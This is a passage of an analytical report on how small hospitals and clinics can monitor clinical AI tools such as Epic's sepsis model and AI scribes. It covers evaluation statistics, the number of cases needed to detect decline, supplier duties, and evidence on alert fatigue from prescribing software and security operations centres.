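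Differences between sites are the main threat to the idea. Price (2022), in *Distributed Governance of Medical AI*, expects AI to behave differently in the well-resourced hospitals that develop it and in poorly resourced clinics. IHI's *AI Governance* warns that assurance labs, which test AI products for many buyers, can fall short when their test conditions do not resemble real care settings. The comparison with medical licences fails here. A doctor who moves to a rural hospital can notice that the patients are different and ask a colleague, but a sepsis model keeps applying the same threshold. Its positive predictive value (PPV) falls wherever sepsis is rarer, so no national certificate can state a PPV that holds everywhere.

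A hub that works on each clinic's own data would avoid part of this problem, but someone would still have to tell it about local changes, such as a new note template. Price's proposal therefore combines local and shared expertise. Each site evaluates the tool locally, and public policy helps it build the capacity to do so.

Central testing also raises the question of who runs the tests. The Coalition for Health AI proposed a network of private assurance labs, which the Biden administration supported and the Trump administration opposes. Palmieri and colleagues report the concern that a coalition with many industry members could entrench the dominant vendors and become a de facto regulator.

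### Duties on suppliers

A clinic that buys a model cannot retrain it and usually cannot inspect it. In its *AHA Letter to FDA on AI enabled Medical Devices* (2025), the American Hospital Association concludes that hospitals support monitoring, but the companies that develop and sell AI tools must be responsible for keeping them sound. The association wants standards that specify which measures vendors should track, which results should trigger further evaluation and what vendors should report to users. Stanford HAI, a university institute for AI research, similarly recommends in a brief on radiology that policymakers consider requiring vendors to provide monitoring after deployment.

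In their current guidance, the Joint Commission (the main US hospital accreditor) and the Coalition for Health AI instead ask each hospital to set up a governance committee, validate models locally and monitor them continuously. Nearly two-thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and Palmieri and colleagues write that for many hospitals the guidance "may be aspirational". They attribute part of the problem to the FDA's decision to concentrate on AI that works without a physician in the loop. *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) explains that for other tools, the FDA's guidance is that clinicians should review the basis of each recommendation and apply their own judgement.

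Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, thinks that rules of this kind can do harm. In 2022 he examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), he concluded that people largely cannot provide the oversight that the policies require, and that the policies can therefore legitimise flawed systems and create a false sense of security. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes him on one practical reason, which is that overseers often have many cases to review on a tight schedule. Suppose a council buys software that scores benefit claims for fraud and has an officer approve each score. If the officer has two minutes per claim and cannot see how the software reached the score, the approval adds little protection. But the council can cite the approval when someone objects to the software, and the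 public can blame the officer. Gaube and colleagues likewise warn of oversight that makes people responsible for harm without giving them the power to prevent it.

Green's remedy, though, puts the burden on the public body that wants the algorithm rather than on the supplier. Before adopting the algorithm, the body would have to justify using it and produce evidence that the planned human oversight works. A small council probably could not do either without help, so it would have to borrow an expert, rely on the supplier's evidence or go without the algorithm.

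Some people accept that last outcome. The Digital Medicine Society says a hospital should not deploy a model unless it can demonstrate that the model works for its own patients, in its own environment. Christopher Longhurst similarly thinks hospitals without a governance committee should not be running AI alerts. The American Hospital Association says many rural and safety-net hospitals lack the staff and money to govern AI and so have not deployed it, but it regards this as a disadvantage for their patients and asks for training and grants.

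The full position is therefore that suppliers know their models and can change them, which deployers usually cannot do, and that asking a deployer for oversight it cannot perform protects nobody. On this view, regulators can make suppliers do the work and check that they have done it, and patients are better off without a system if nobody can show that it works locally.

The claim about regulators is the most fragile. US developers of certified health record software currently have to disclose 31 facts about each AI tool, including its training data, fairness tests and maintenance schedule. In January 2026 the US health department proposed a rule, HTI-5, that would abolish this requirement, which the department says has no demonstrated clinical usefulness. In The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), Michael Craige, who runs the company Precoh, objects that every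 buyer would then have to investigate every algorithm for itself. The rule was not yet final when he wrote in August 2026.

Even the hospitals' own request has a large gap. The association asks the FDA to confirm that its monitoring standards would not cover administrative AI or clinical decision support tools whose advice a clinician reviews independently. Scribes may well count as administrative AI, and many of the predictive models that small hospitals get from their EHR vendor could count as decision support tools of this kind. The exemption for decision support also assumes that clinicians' review is an effective safeguard, which Green disputes.

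### Where the four positions part

Seven questions divide these three positions from each other and from reliance on tools. Evidence can settle some of them at least in part.

1. Can tools detect failure at a small site? Reliance on tools requires it. If a clinic has too few cases for its figures to mean much, a local expert would struggle with them too, and the advantage would pass to a hub or supplier that can pool data from many sites.
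2. Do staff respond to alerts? A correct warning that nobody acts on protects no patient, whoever set the limit. Advocates of local experts expect fewer useless alerts if someone who knows the ward chooses the limits.
3. Do staff catch the tool's mistakes? US policy on decision support assumes that clinicians will. Automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output without enough checking, is a reason to doubt it.
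4. Can AI supply the judgement? If an AI reviewer could work out that a new template, and not the scribe, was causing the errors, the main argument for human experts of either kind would lose much of its force. Bainbridge's question about the alarm would then apply to the reviewer.
5. Can suppliers be trusted? They have the best access to the model, but a supplier that reports a fault may lose sales.
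6. Who answers in law? A deployer may hand over every technical task and still be liable to the patient. In that case it needs someone who understands enough to decide whether to rely on the supplier or the tool.
7. Does sharing work? A hub has to serve clinics with different records, patients and routines at a price they can pay. If each clinic needs nearly as much expert time as it would on its own, sharing saves little.

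## Whether a dashboard can detect failure at a small site

A dashboard can detect a failing model only if it measures the right thing and has enough cases to measure. The second version of Epic's sepsis model is a good test of both conditions, because three research teams published detailed evaluations of it in 2026. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. The studies tested the model's accuracy, not oversight of it, but the researchers had to make the same choices as someone setting up a dashboard.

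### One model, many scores

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the model at Tufts Medicine, a three-hospital system around Boston. The model ran in silent mode, so clinicians did not see its scores. Over eleven weeks the hospitals had 31,951 eligible hospitalisations, including emergency visits, of which 1,049 (3.3%) involved sepsis. The team calculated the AUROC in three ways.

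| Method | AUROC | PPV at an alert threshold of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| One score per patient | 0.86 | 14.5% |
| Hour by hour | 0.62 | 4% |
| Hour by hour, with alerts muted for eight hours | 0.53 | not given |

The first method, the usual one in clinical journals, reduces each hospitalisation to a single score. For patients who developed sepsis, this is the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for everyone else it is the highest of the whole stay. The AUROC then compares the two groups' scores.

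The second method is closer to what a nurse experiences. Every hour, starting two hours after admission, the team took each patient's highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight hours. They calculated an AUROC for each hour of the stay and averaged the results, giving more weight to hours with more patients.

The results differ mainly because the first method requires the analyst to know when the sepsis began in order to pick the right eight hours, and nobody knows that at the time. If a patient triggers a false alert on Monday and develops sepsis on Thursday, the first method leaves out Monday's alert, while the second counts it as an error. Patients without sepsis also went home after a median of 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for those with sepsis, so they had little time to trigger a false alert. This improves the first result further.

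The third figure reflects a setting that many hospitals use to spare staff repeated alerts, which mutes a patient's alerts for some hours after one fires. Patients who go on to develop sepsis often trigger a false alert early in their stay, and muting can then suppress a later, correct one. With eight hours of muting, the model was barely better than guessing.

The right figure depends on how the hospital uses the model. If it uses the model once per patient, to decide who goes on a watchlist, the first method is a reasonable guide. If nurses must respond to every alert, the second is better, although its result depends on the time windows the analyst picks. Seismometer, Epic's monitoring software, takes each patient's highest score by default, so a hospital that accepts the default will see a result closer to the more favourable figure.

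The AUROC also depends on which patients are included and how sepsis is defined. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the model silently on 198,494 visits to Mass General Brigham hospitals in Massachusetts. They got an AUROC of 0.89 using the definition common in research. But two-thirds of the visits were by emergency patients who went home the same day, very few of whom had sepsis. The AUROC was 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department, for whom the prediction is harder and matters more.

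The team then repeated the analysis with two other official definitions of sepsis. The last column below gives the number of cases at the system's two critical access hospitals over about five and a half months.

| Definition | Main use | Share of all visits | AUROC | Cases at two small hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 2.9% | 0.89 | 102 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 | 31 |
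| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 1.2% | 0.94 | 19 |

A quality manager might well choose SEP-1, because US hospitals already use it in their quality reports, and would conclude that the model is outstanding. A colleague who used the surveillance definition would get 0.85 from the same scores. There is no accepted standard for making such choices. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) examined 25 reviews of the field and found that nearly everybody recommends monitoring, but that the measures, the thresholds for action and the responses vary widely.

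A standard template from the supplier would at least make hospitals' figures comparable. The alert threshold is harder to standardise.

### Why a limit from another hospital can fail

The largest of the three studies, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), covers 227,091 visits to four US health systems, all using the model in live care. To compare the systems fairly, the team found the score for each system at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

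| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases without a usable score | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

Michigan would have missed many more cases with Emory's threshold of 37, and Emory's staff would have had many more false alerts with Michigan's 14. The thresholds differed this much even though each system had already fine-tuned the model on its own past patients. A higher AUROC did not guarantee better alerts. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC of the four but a lower PPV than Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common.

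The last row of the table reflects another choice about which patients to count. Epic advises users to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available yet. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who met the definition of sepsis within that hour, before the laboratory had reported. If Michigan counted them as missed, its sensitivity would be 42% instead of 60%. Leaving them out is defensible, since doctors had probably already suspected an infection in many of them. But a hospital with a slow laboratory could exclude a large share of its cases this way while its dashboard still showed a sensitivity of 60%.

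Differences in age have a similar effect. Among patients without sepsis at Tufts, with the threshold at 25, the model raised a false alert for fewer than 1% of those under 34 and 32% of those over 69. A rural hospital with mostly elderly patients could therefore expect a far higher rate of false alerts than a city hospital with the same software and threshold.

Wong and colleagues conclude that hospitals need to evaluate the model on their own data. A dashboard makes that easier, provided the hospital has enough data.

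### Sixty-six cases a year

Suppose that a small hospital has 2,000 visits a year and the same sepsis rate as Tufts, 3.3%. It then has 66 cases a year. If the model catches about 40 of them, the dashboard will show a sensitivity of roughly 60%. The usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 66) = 0.118

or about 12 percentage points either way. After a full year, the hospital knows only that the sensitivity probably lies between 48% and 72%.

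Now suppose that an update to the patient records damages the model and its true sensitivity falls from 60% to 45%. To find out how long a dashboard would need to detect this, one can use a standard formula for comparing two proportions, given by Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*:

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of sepsis cases needed in each of two equal periods, one before the change and one after. The old sensitivity is p₁, the new one is p₂ and their average is p̄. The figure 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. With p₁ = 0.60, p₂ = 0.45 and p̄ = 0.525, the formula becomes

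n = (1.384 + 0.588)² / 0.0225 = 173

The small hospital needs two sets of 173 cases, and each set takes 2.6 years to collect. MetroHealth recorded 1,850 cases in a little over a year, so it could collect each set in about five weeks. The same formula gives the time needed to detect other changes.

| Fall in sensitivity | Cases per period | Hospital with 66 cases a year | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|
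| 60% to 52.5% | 686 | 10.4 years | 20 weeks |
| 60% to 45% | 173 | 2.6 years | 5 weeks |
| 60% to 30% | 42 | 8 months | 9 days |
| 60% to 20% | 23 | 4 months | 5 days |

A small hospital's dashboard can detect a collapse within months, but not a serious decline. In the 2.6 years after a fall to 45%, the model would miss about 26 patients it would have caught before.

The time needed depends partly on the design of the test. If the hospital knew its old sensitivity exactly, it would need about 85 cases after the change, which would take about 15 months. It could also get a faster warning by accepting more false alarms. But it would need a source for the old figure, and the results from the four health systems show that another hospital's figure is a poor substitute.

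Real small hospitals may have even fewer cases. If the two critical access hospitals in Massachusetts have equal shares of the cases that Dutta and colleagues counted, each sees about 110 a year under Sepsis-3 but only about 20 under SEP-1. Under SEP-1, each would need more than eight years of cases in each period to detect a fall to 45%.

Comparisons between patient groups are the least reliable at a small site. Suppose a group has ten sepsis cases and the model's true sensitivity is 60% for every group. The group's measured sensitivity would fall outside the 25% tolerance in Seismometer's fairness audit about one time in three by chance alone.

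The dashboard estimates PPV more precisely, because alerts are more common than cases. At the rates found at Tufts, the small hospital would have about 280 flagged patients a year, enough to estimate a PPV of 14.5% to within about four percentage points. Within a year, the hospital would learn that roughly six in seven flagged patients do not have sepsis.

A staff statistician would have the same 66 cases and the same margin of error. But a model with 60% sensitivity misses about 26 patients a year at this hospital, few enough for a doctor or experienced nurse to read every record. If most of them came through the same ward, or all lacked the same blood test, that person might notice the pattern long before any statistical test reached significance. This is a reason to have local clinical staff, though not necessarily a data scientist.

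### Outcomes that arrive late or never

These calculations assume the hospital knows which patients had sepsis. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of ways to detect and correct failing models, reports that confirmed outcomes in clinical settings are often late or infeasible to obtain.

When the only problem with an outcome is that it arrives late, a hospital can track an earlier one. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* gives the example of a model that predicts whether patients will survive for 30 days. The hospital could check how well the model predicts five-day survival and treat a drop in performance as a "canary", or early warning. This shortens the delay, but fewer patients die within five days than within 30, so a small hospital would have even fewer deaths to count.

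Sometimes nobody collects the outcome. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* (Faust, 2024) describes Control Tower, a Mayo Clinic model that predicts which inpatients need palliative care. The team meant to build a data feed showing who actually received it, but other work took priority and they never did. They monitored the model's predictions for unusual shifts instead. If data scientists at one of the richest US health systems could not find time to build the feed, a clinic with no data scientists is unlikely to build one.

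Automation can also remove the information needed to check the AI. While a radiologist reads every X-ray, a hospital can compare the AI's findings with the radiologist's report. Five radiology societies recommend this comparison in *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology*, because hospitals cannot calculate sensitivity or positive predictive value in real time. If the AI reports normal X-rays by itself, there is no radiologist's report to compare. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists should then report a random sample of the images that the AI called normal. Software can draw the sample, but the hospital must still pay a radiologist to read it.

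A less obvious problem with sepsis is that Wong and colleagues could count a patient as a case only if doctors had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. If the model and the doctors both missed a patient's sepsis, the miss did not lower the model's measured sensitivity. An alert could also seem correct because it led a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics that made the patient count as a case. The rate of recorded sepsis did not change after the new model replaced the old one, which suggests that this effect was small. But the old model had also raised alerts, so the comparison cannot rule out the effect.

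### When success looks like failure

Treatment can distort the figures in the opposite direction. Consider again the model that flags heart failure patients likely to return to hospital. Of every ten patients it flags, two would come back if nobody intervened, so its true PPV is 20%. If nurses phone every flagged patient and prevent a quarter of the returns, the dashboard will show a PPV of 15%. If the calls prevent every return, it will show zero. A manager who relied on that figure might retrain or abandon a model that was working as intended.

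*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) measured this effect in simulations where the model never changed. When the model's alerts led doctors to treat an extra 16% of patients, the observed sensitivity was off by about 40% of its true value and the positive predictive value by about 65%.

Each known remedy has a drawback. A hospital could hide the model's output for a random group of patients and measure accuracy on them, but if the model helps, those patients lose the benefit. It could track whether patients do better overall, but a disappointing result might mean only that staff ignore the alerts or that the treatment does not work. Ansari and colleagues propose estimating how much the treatment reduces the risk and correcting the figures accordingly. In their simulations the corrected figures closely matched the true ones.

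That correction requires someone to work out which other factors influence both treatment and outcome, and no test can confirm that the list of factors is complete. An expert could do this once for many hospitals if the treatment works about equally well in all of them. For now, the method works only for models that make one yes-or-no prediction per patient, which excludes a sepsis model that produces a new score every 15 minutes.

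The negative predictive value, the share of unflagged patients who turn out not to have the condition, avoids the problem if staff act only on alerts. But when the condition is rare, this share barely falls as the tool misses more cases. In the hypothetical hospital, a fall in sensitivity from 60% to 45% would lower it only from about 98.5% to 98%.

### Free text and the work of setting up a monitor

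An AI scribe's notes have no clear later outcome to check them against, and two good notes of the same visit can use different words. A simple count of errors is not enough, because it gives a clumsy sentence the same weight as a missing allergy, which can kill a patient.

Researchers often measure things that are easier to track than failures. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) cites a trial that monitored AI scribes used by 20 providers over 8,527 visits. The trial recorded documentation time and burnout, but not whether the notes were accurate or complete.

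The number of cases is less of an obstacle here, since even a small clinic writes thousands of notes a year. Finding time to check them is harder. Detecting a rise in medication errors from one to four per hundred notes requires 425 notes from each period, according to the formula used for sepsis. If carefully comparing a note with the recording takes ten minutes, someone who can recognise a wrong dose would need about 71 hours for each period. Counting clinicians' own corrections, as Inova plans to do with drafted replies, takes far less time but misses the errors they overlook.

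People who build such systems for a living also find monitoring difficult. Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, surveyed 91 practitioners in 11 countries. About a third of them described the challenges they faced:

| Challenge | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Extra work and cost, including false alarms | 40% |
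| Setting up the monitor, including choosing measures and alert limits | 31% |
| Connecting it to the existing system | 21% |
| Poor data or missing outcomes | 8% |

Many respondents monitored generative AI by hand because they could not find suitable automated tools. One said a generic monitor was not feasible because answers vary so much between subjects. Another complained of a "lack of plug-and-play monitoring tools for small-scale systems", the kind of tools a clinic would need.

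Only about thirty people answered this question. Few of the practitioners surveyed had worked in healthcare, which may explain why missing outcomes rank so low, but nearly nine in ten had qualifications in computing. If choosing measures and limits is hard for them, it is unlikely to be easier for a clinic's office manager. The most popular request was for software that sets up monitors automatically, so tools may eventually take over more of this work.

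### Pooling data

Hickey and colleagues recommend combining data across centres when a single centre cannot recruit enough patients. Ten hospitals with 66 cases a year each would reach 173 cases in a little over three months. They would not have to exchange patient records. Wong and colleagues analysed each health system's data separately and pooled only the results. Luis and colleagues built their X-ray monitor the same way, keeping images inside each NHS trust and sending only summary figures to the shared dashboard.

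Pooling works well for a fault that affects every hospital, such as a bad update from the supplier, but badly for a local fault, such as one caused by a new laboratory code or note template. If sensitivity falls from 60% to 45% at one of the ten hospitals, the pooled figure falls only to 58.5%. By the same formula, detecting a change that small would take nearly 17,000 cases per period, or about 25 years. The pooled data could still help by showing how much hospitals normally differ, so that a very unusual one stands out.

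### Watching the inputs

A hospital that has no outcome data can monitor the model's inputs. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, tested this on 239,235 chest X-rays from a three-site hospital system in Ontario. Their model's average AUROC hardly changed when Covid-19 arrived, but a monitor that compared the images and the model's outputs with earlier ones detected the change in the data after a delay.

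This result can support either side. The monitor detected a new disease that did not show up in the performance figures. But if the AUROC was a fair measure, the disease had done little harm to the model's performance, and somebody would have had to investigate the warning to find that out.

The method also needs a lot of data. In one experiment, the team gradually increased the share of male patients. With 4,000 images, the monitor detected an increase of 40%, but with 500, no increase came close to statistical significance. Kore and colleagues point out that a large radiology provider takes 4,000 chest X-rays in days, while a smaller one may need months. The monitor could detect a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but it took a 30% increase in patients over 65 before it detected a change, and the researchers could not explain why. A small hospital would therefore struggle to know which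 changes its monitor could miss.

### Simple checks

Many failures can be detected without statistics. Faust includes a log of errors from Control Tower, most of which were ordinary computer faults. A server restarted without warning, a security certificate needed renewal, and a nightly database update ran late and corrupted the morning's scores. The team's dashboard included a plain count of the predictions made each day, and a count of zero means something has broken.

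This check works at any size. The hypothetical hospital has five or six visits a day, and at MetroHealth the typical patient received 11 scores. At that rate the hospital would produce about 60 scores a day, so an outage would be obvious by evening. A check for missing data is almost as easy. If the model normally receives a blood count for most patients and suddenly receives none, the hospital can see the problem without waiting for 173 sepsis cases. A supplier could switch on both checks for every customer, with nearly the same limits at each hospital.

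Dashboards also take little time to check once they are built. Four members of the Mayo team took month-long turns checking theirs on Mondays and Thursdays. A session usually took five to ten minutes if nothing was wrong. Building the dashboard had taken six months, but Faust published the code.

Repairs depend on IT staff being available. When Mayo furloughed IT staff during the pandemic, faults that they would normally have fixed the same day took up to a week. The Mayo team therefore had a colour-coded procedure for telling clinicians what to do in the meantime. Yellow meant that scores might be out of date and that staff should use their discretion, and red meant that they should not use the tool. A small hospital that relies on an outside IT contractor could face such delays all the time. A clinic could copy Mayo's procedure without any technical expertise.

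Other faults are harder to identify. The Mayo team noticed that the model was receiving fewer and fewer results for troponin, a blood test for heart damage. The hospital had adopted a new laboratory code that the model did not recognise, but doctors ordering fewer tests or a change in the patients could have caused the same decline. The team fixed the fault by linking the new code to the old one. According to *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, an interview study, even a switch to different laboratory equipment can make a model's predictions fail.

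The dashboard showed the falling count, but people who knew both the model and the hospital had to explain it. Faust argues that no fixed signal can reveal such errors to an IT group without clinical or data science expertise. Even among experts, one may dismiss a 5% shift that another considers urgent. The Mayo team settled these questions by emailing one another, which a clinic with a single IT person cannot do.

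## Whether staff respond to alerts

The people who read the Control Tower dashboard at the Mayo Clinic knew the model well, so they became curious when the count of troponin results fell. In a small clinic, the alerts may go to a nurse or an office manager who knows little about the model and already has a full day's work. That person may also respond less after many false or irrelevant alerts, a problem known as alert fatigue.

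Trials of AI monitoring dashboards have mostly tested whether the software detects a problem, and there seems to be no good study of what staff do next. The closest evidence comes from drug warnings in prescribing software and alarms that security software sends to analysts, neither of which concerns oversight of an AI system. A doctor who dismisses a drug warning is deciding whether to use a program's advice about one patient. Security analysts' work is more similar to AI oversight because they monitor whole computer systems, but they look for intruders rather than a failing model.

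### Why most alerts are false

When a problem is rare, even a fairly accurate alarm is usually wrong. PPV depends on three figures:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Prevalence is the share of patients who have the condition, and specificity is the share of the others left unflagged. Suppose a sepsis model has a sensitivity of 62% and a specificity of 87.6%, and 3.3% of patients have sepsis, as at Tufts. Then

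PPV = (0.62 × 0.033) / (0.62 × 0.033 + 0.124 × 0.967) = 0.0205 / 0.1404 = 14.6%

Out of 1,000 patients, the model correctly flags about 20 and wrongly flags about 120. It wrongly flags only one in eight patients without sepsis, but they outnumber patients with sepsis 29 to 1. Even with a sensitivity of 100%, the PPV would be only about 22%. For half the alerts to be correct at the original sensitivity, the specificity would have to be about 98%.

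Overlooking this effect is called the base-rate fallacy. Stefan Axelsson pointed out in 2000 that the effect limits software that detects attacks on computer networks, because attacks are rare compared with ordinary traffic. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the research since then, still lists it among the main causes of alert fatigue.

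A governance dashboard has the same problem. Suppose a clinic has five AI tools and the dashboard checks ten measures for each, once for all patients and once for each of four subgroups, every week. That makes about 1,000 checks a month. If each check has a 1% chance of raising an alarm when nothing is wrong, the clinic gets about ten false alarms a month, or 120 a year. Perhaps one or two of its tools really fail in that time. Even if two fail and the dashboard catches both, only two of about 122 alarms are real.

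The alarms would come in clusters, because one week of bad data or one real failure could set off a dozen checks at once. Staff would therefore have fewer than 120 separate incidents to look into, though most would still be false alarms.

The clinic could require stronger evidence before each alarm, but it would then wait longer for the real ones. The small hospital with 66 sepsis cases a year illustrates this delay. The last column shows how long the hospital needs to collect enough cases for each of the two periods it compares, based on the earlier formula applied to a fall in the model's sensitivity from 60% to 45%.

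| Chance of a false alarm per check | False alarms a year from 1,000 checks a month | Time to collect cases for each period |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 600 | 2.6 years |
| 1% | 120 | 3.9 years |
| 0.1% | 12 | 5.7 years |

### What doctors do with drug warnings

Prescribing software warns a doctor when two drugs may interact badly. The doctor can follow the warning or override it by prescribing anyway. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and reported an average override rate of 79.8%, with individual studies ranging from 55% to 96%.

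Many of these overrides are correct. A doctor may know that the patient has taken both drugs together for years, or may plan to monitor the patient closely. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of overrides. In most of them, pharmacists or doctors judged whether the override was justified. The share of justified overrides ranged from 29% to 100%. If most overrides are justified, a high override rate may show only that the software produces many unhelpful alerts and doctors correctly dismiss them.

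One study in the review, by Nanji and colleagues, undermines that reading. It covered several kinds of alert for outpatients, and these are four of them:

| Alert | Share overridden | Share of overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 77% | 92% |
| Duplicate drug | 29% | 82% |
| Drug interaction | 60% | 12% |
| Kidney function | 78% | 12% |

The doctors overrode kidney warnings about as often as allergy warnings. Their overrides of allergy warnings were usually right, but the reviewers judged that the doctors had mistakenly overridden roughly two-thirds of all kidney warnings. The figure for duplicate drugs shows that the doctors did not dismiss every warning, but their overrides did not match how useful the warnings were.

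Judgements of which overrides are appropriate vary widely, however. In two studies of intensive care units, from 2016 and 2017, reviewers judged 82% and 0% of drug-interaction overrides appropriate. Reviewers within a study generally agreed, so the gap probably comes from differences in the alerts or the criteria. Evidence of harm is more limited, as only five of the 23 studies looked at injuries from drugs. Poly and colleagues list all five as finding more injuries after inappropriate overrides.

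The objection that overrides are often correct is even stronger for the clinic's dashboard. With 120 false alarms and two real ones, a manager who dismisses every alarm unread is right 98% of the time. The dismissal rate therefore can't show whether a manager ignores the alarms or investigates each one and dismisses only the false ones.

### Overload and habituation

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested two explanations of why people stop responding to alerts. One is cognitive overload, in which people receive more information than they have time to sort and miss useful alerts among useless ones. The other is desensitisation, in which people respond to an alert while it is new and then get used to it. An organisation should send fewer useless alerts if overload is the cause, but changing an alert's appearance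 might be enough if people have grown used to it.

The team studied 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of safety-net clinics in and around New York City. These clinics resemble North Country much more than they resemble an academic hospital. The records covered three and a half years and included about 1.3 million reminders, such as a prompt to offer a vaccine, and 326,000 drug warnings. A typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year and accepted about a fifth of them. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug warnings. That rate had little room to fall, so the clearest results concern the reminders.

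To test for overload, the team compared clinicians with one another:

- For each additional reminder per visit, a clinician was 30% less likely to accept any given reminder.
- For each rise of five percentage points in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year, acceptance fell by 10%.
- The number of patients or visits a clinician handled made no measurable difference.

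If the effect compounds as it does in the statistical model, three more reminders per visit would cut acceptance by about two thirds.

To test for desensitisation, the team followed six newly introduced reminders month by month. Only one, a flu vaccine reminder for patients over 65, showed an early peak and then a decline, probably because patients seen late in the season had already had the vaccine elsewhere.

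The New York study is decent evidence for overload but weak evidence against desensitisation. Six reminders are few, and an earlier study by Embi and Leonard did find desensitisation. In that study, doctors' response rate to alerts asking them to refer patients to a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. The overload result is also uncertain, since clinicians who receive many reminders may differ from their colleagues in ways the records don't show. Ancker and colleagues were surprised to find that clinicians who received more drug warnings accepted more reminders, and they suspect that an unmeasured factor was responsible.

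The finding about repeated reminders is the most useful for dashboard design. When a reminder appeared again for the same patient, clinicians overrode it 88% of the time if they had overridden it the first time, compared with 52% if they had accepted it. Often the original reason for overriding it still applied. But a dashboard that reports the same breach every Monday until somebody resets it will also train its reader to dismiss the alert, and the reader may not notice when the breach gets worse.

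### Measuring fatigue

There is little agreement on how to tell whether staff have alert fatigue. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews on alerts. Only one gave a working definition of alert fatigue, and it used the number of alerts as a proxy. Ten reported override rates, but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate.

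Mistaking other causes of overrides for fatigue can lead to the wrong remedy. Ray and colleagues discuss Nanji's study, in which drug-interaction alerts had the most inappropriate overrides but not the highest override rate overall. Fatigue should affect all kinds of alert about equally, so they suspect that doctors underestimated the danger of drug interactions or that the alerts were badly designed. If so, reducing the number of alerts might do little good and could remove some that matter, while stating the danger more clearly might help.

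One proposed definition of alert fatigue is a significant and lasting fall in the rate of appropriate responses, compared with an earlier baseline and after allowing for other causes. Nobody has validated this measure, but a small site could use an approximation of it. By the formula used for sepsis, detecting a fall in appropriate responses from 90% to 70% requires 62 alarms in each period, or about six months' worth at ten a month. Someone would have to judge each response, but a colleague without statistical training could do much of this by checking whether the person who closed the alarm had looked up the figures and written down a cause.

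Interviews with family doctors suggest why responses are poor in small practices. *Understanding “Alert Fatigue” in Primary Care* (Litchfield, 2025) brought together nine studies, five of them from the UK. The doctors valued alerts as a safeguard in a busy surgery, and some felt uneasy about ignoring one. But they complained of too many alerts, doubted their accuracy and had too little time in a consultation to deal with them. Slow software and poor connections also delayed alerts, a problem North Country had too. The doctors wanted training and some control over how often alerts appeared and what they contained.

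### What security analysts do with alarms

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that reads and acts on alerts from an organisation's security software. Its analysts do this full-time, whereas a clinic would expect somebody to handle alerts from its AI dashboard between other jobs.

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 people who worked in security operations centres (SOCs) and interviewed 21 from seven SOCs. The title comes from an analyst who said that 99% of the team's alarms were false and that they still had to look at them. When the researchers asked further, they found that most of these alarms were what one analyst called benign triggers, meaning that the software had correctly detected what it was set to detect, but the activity was harmless. One client sold drop tables, a type of folding table, and each sale set off an alarm for a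 database attack because "drop table" is also a command that deletes data. The analysts couldn't switch the rule off, since a real attacker might use the same words.

AI monitoring will also produce many alerts with harmless causes. For example, a drift alarm may go off because a clinic has started a weekly session for elderly patients. The alarm is correct that the data have changed, so no statistical improvement will remove it, and someone has to know about the session to recognise that the cause is harmless.

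Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, analysed 115 million alerts from a US supercomputing centre with a nine-member security team. The network monitor produced between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. About one in 10,000 alerts related to a successful attack, while 49% were benign triggers and at least 27% were failed attempts. The monitor also missed four of the 11 successful attacks during the four years studied.

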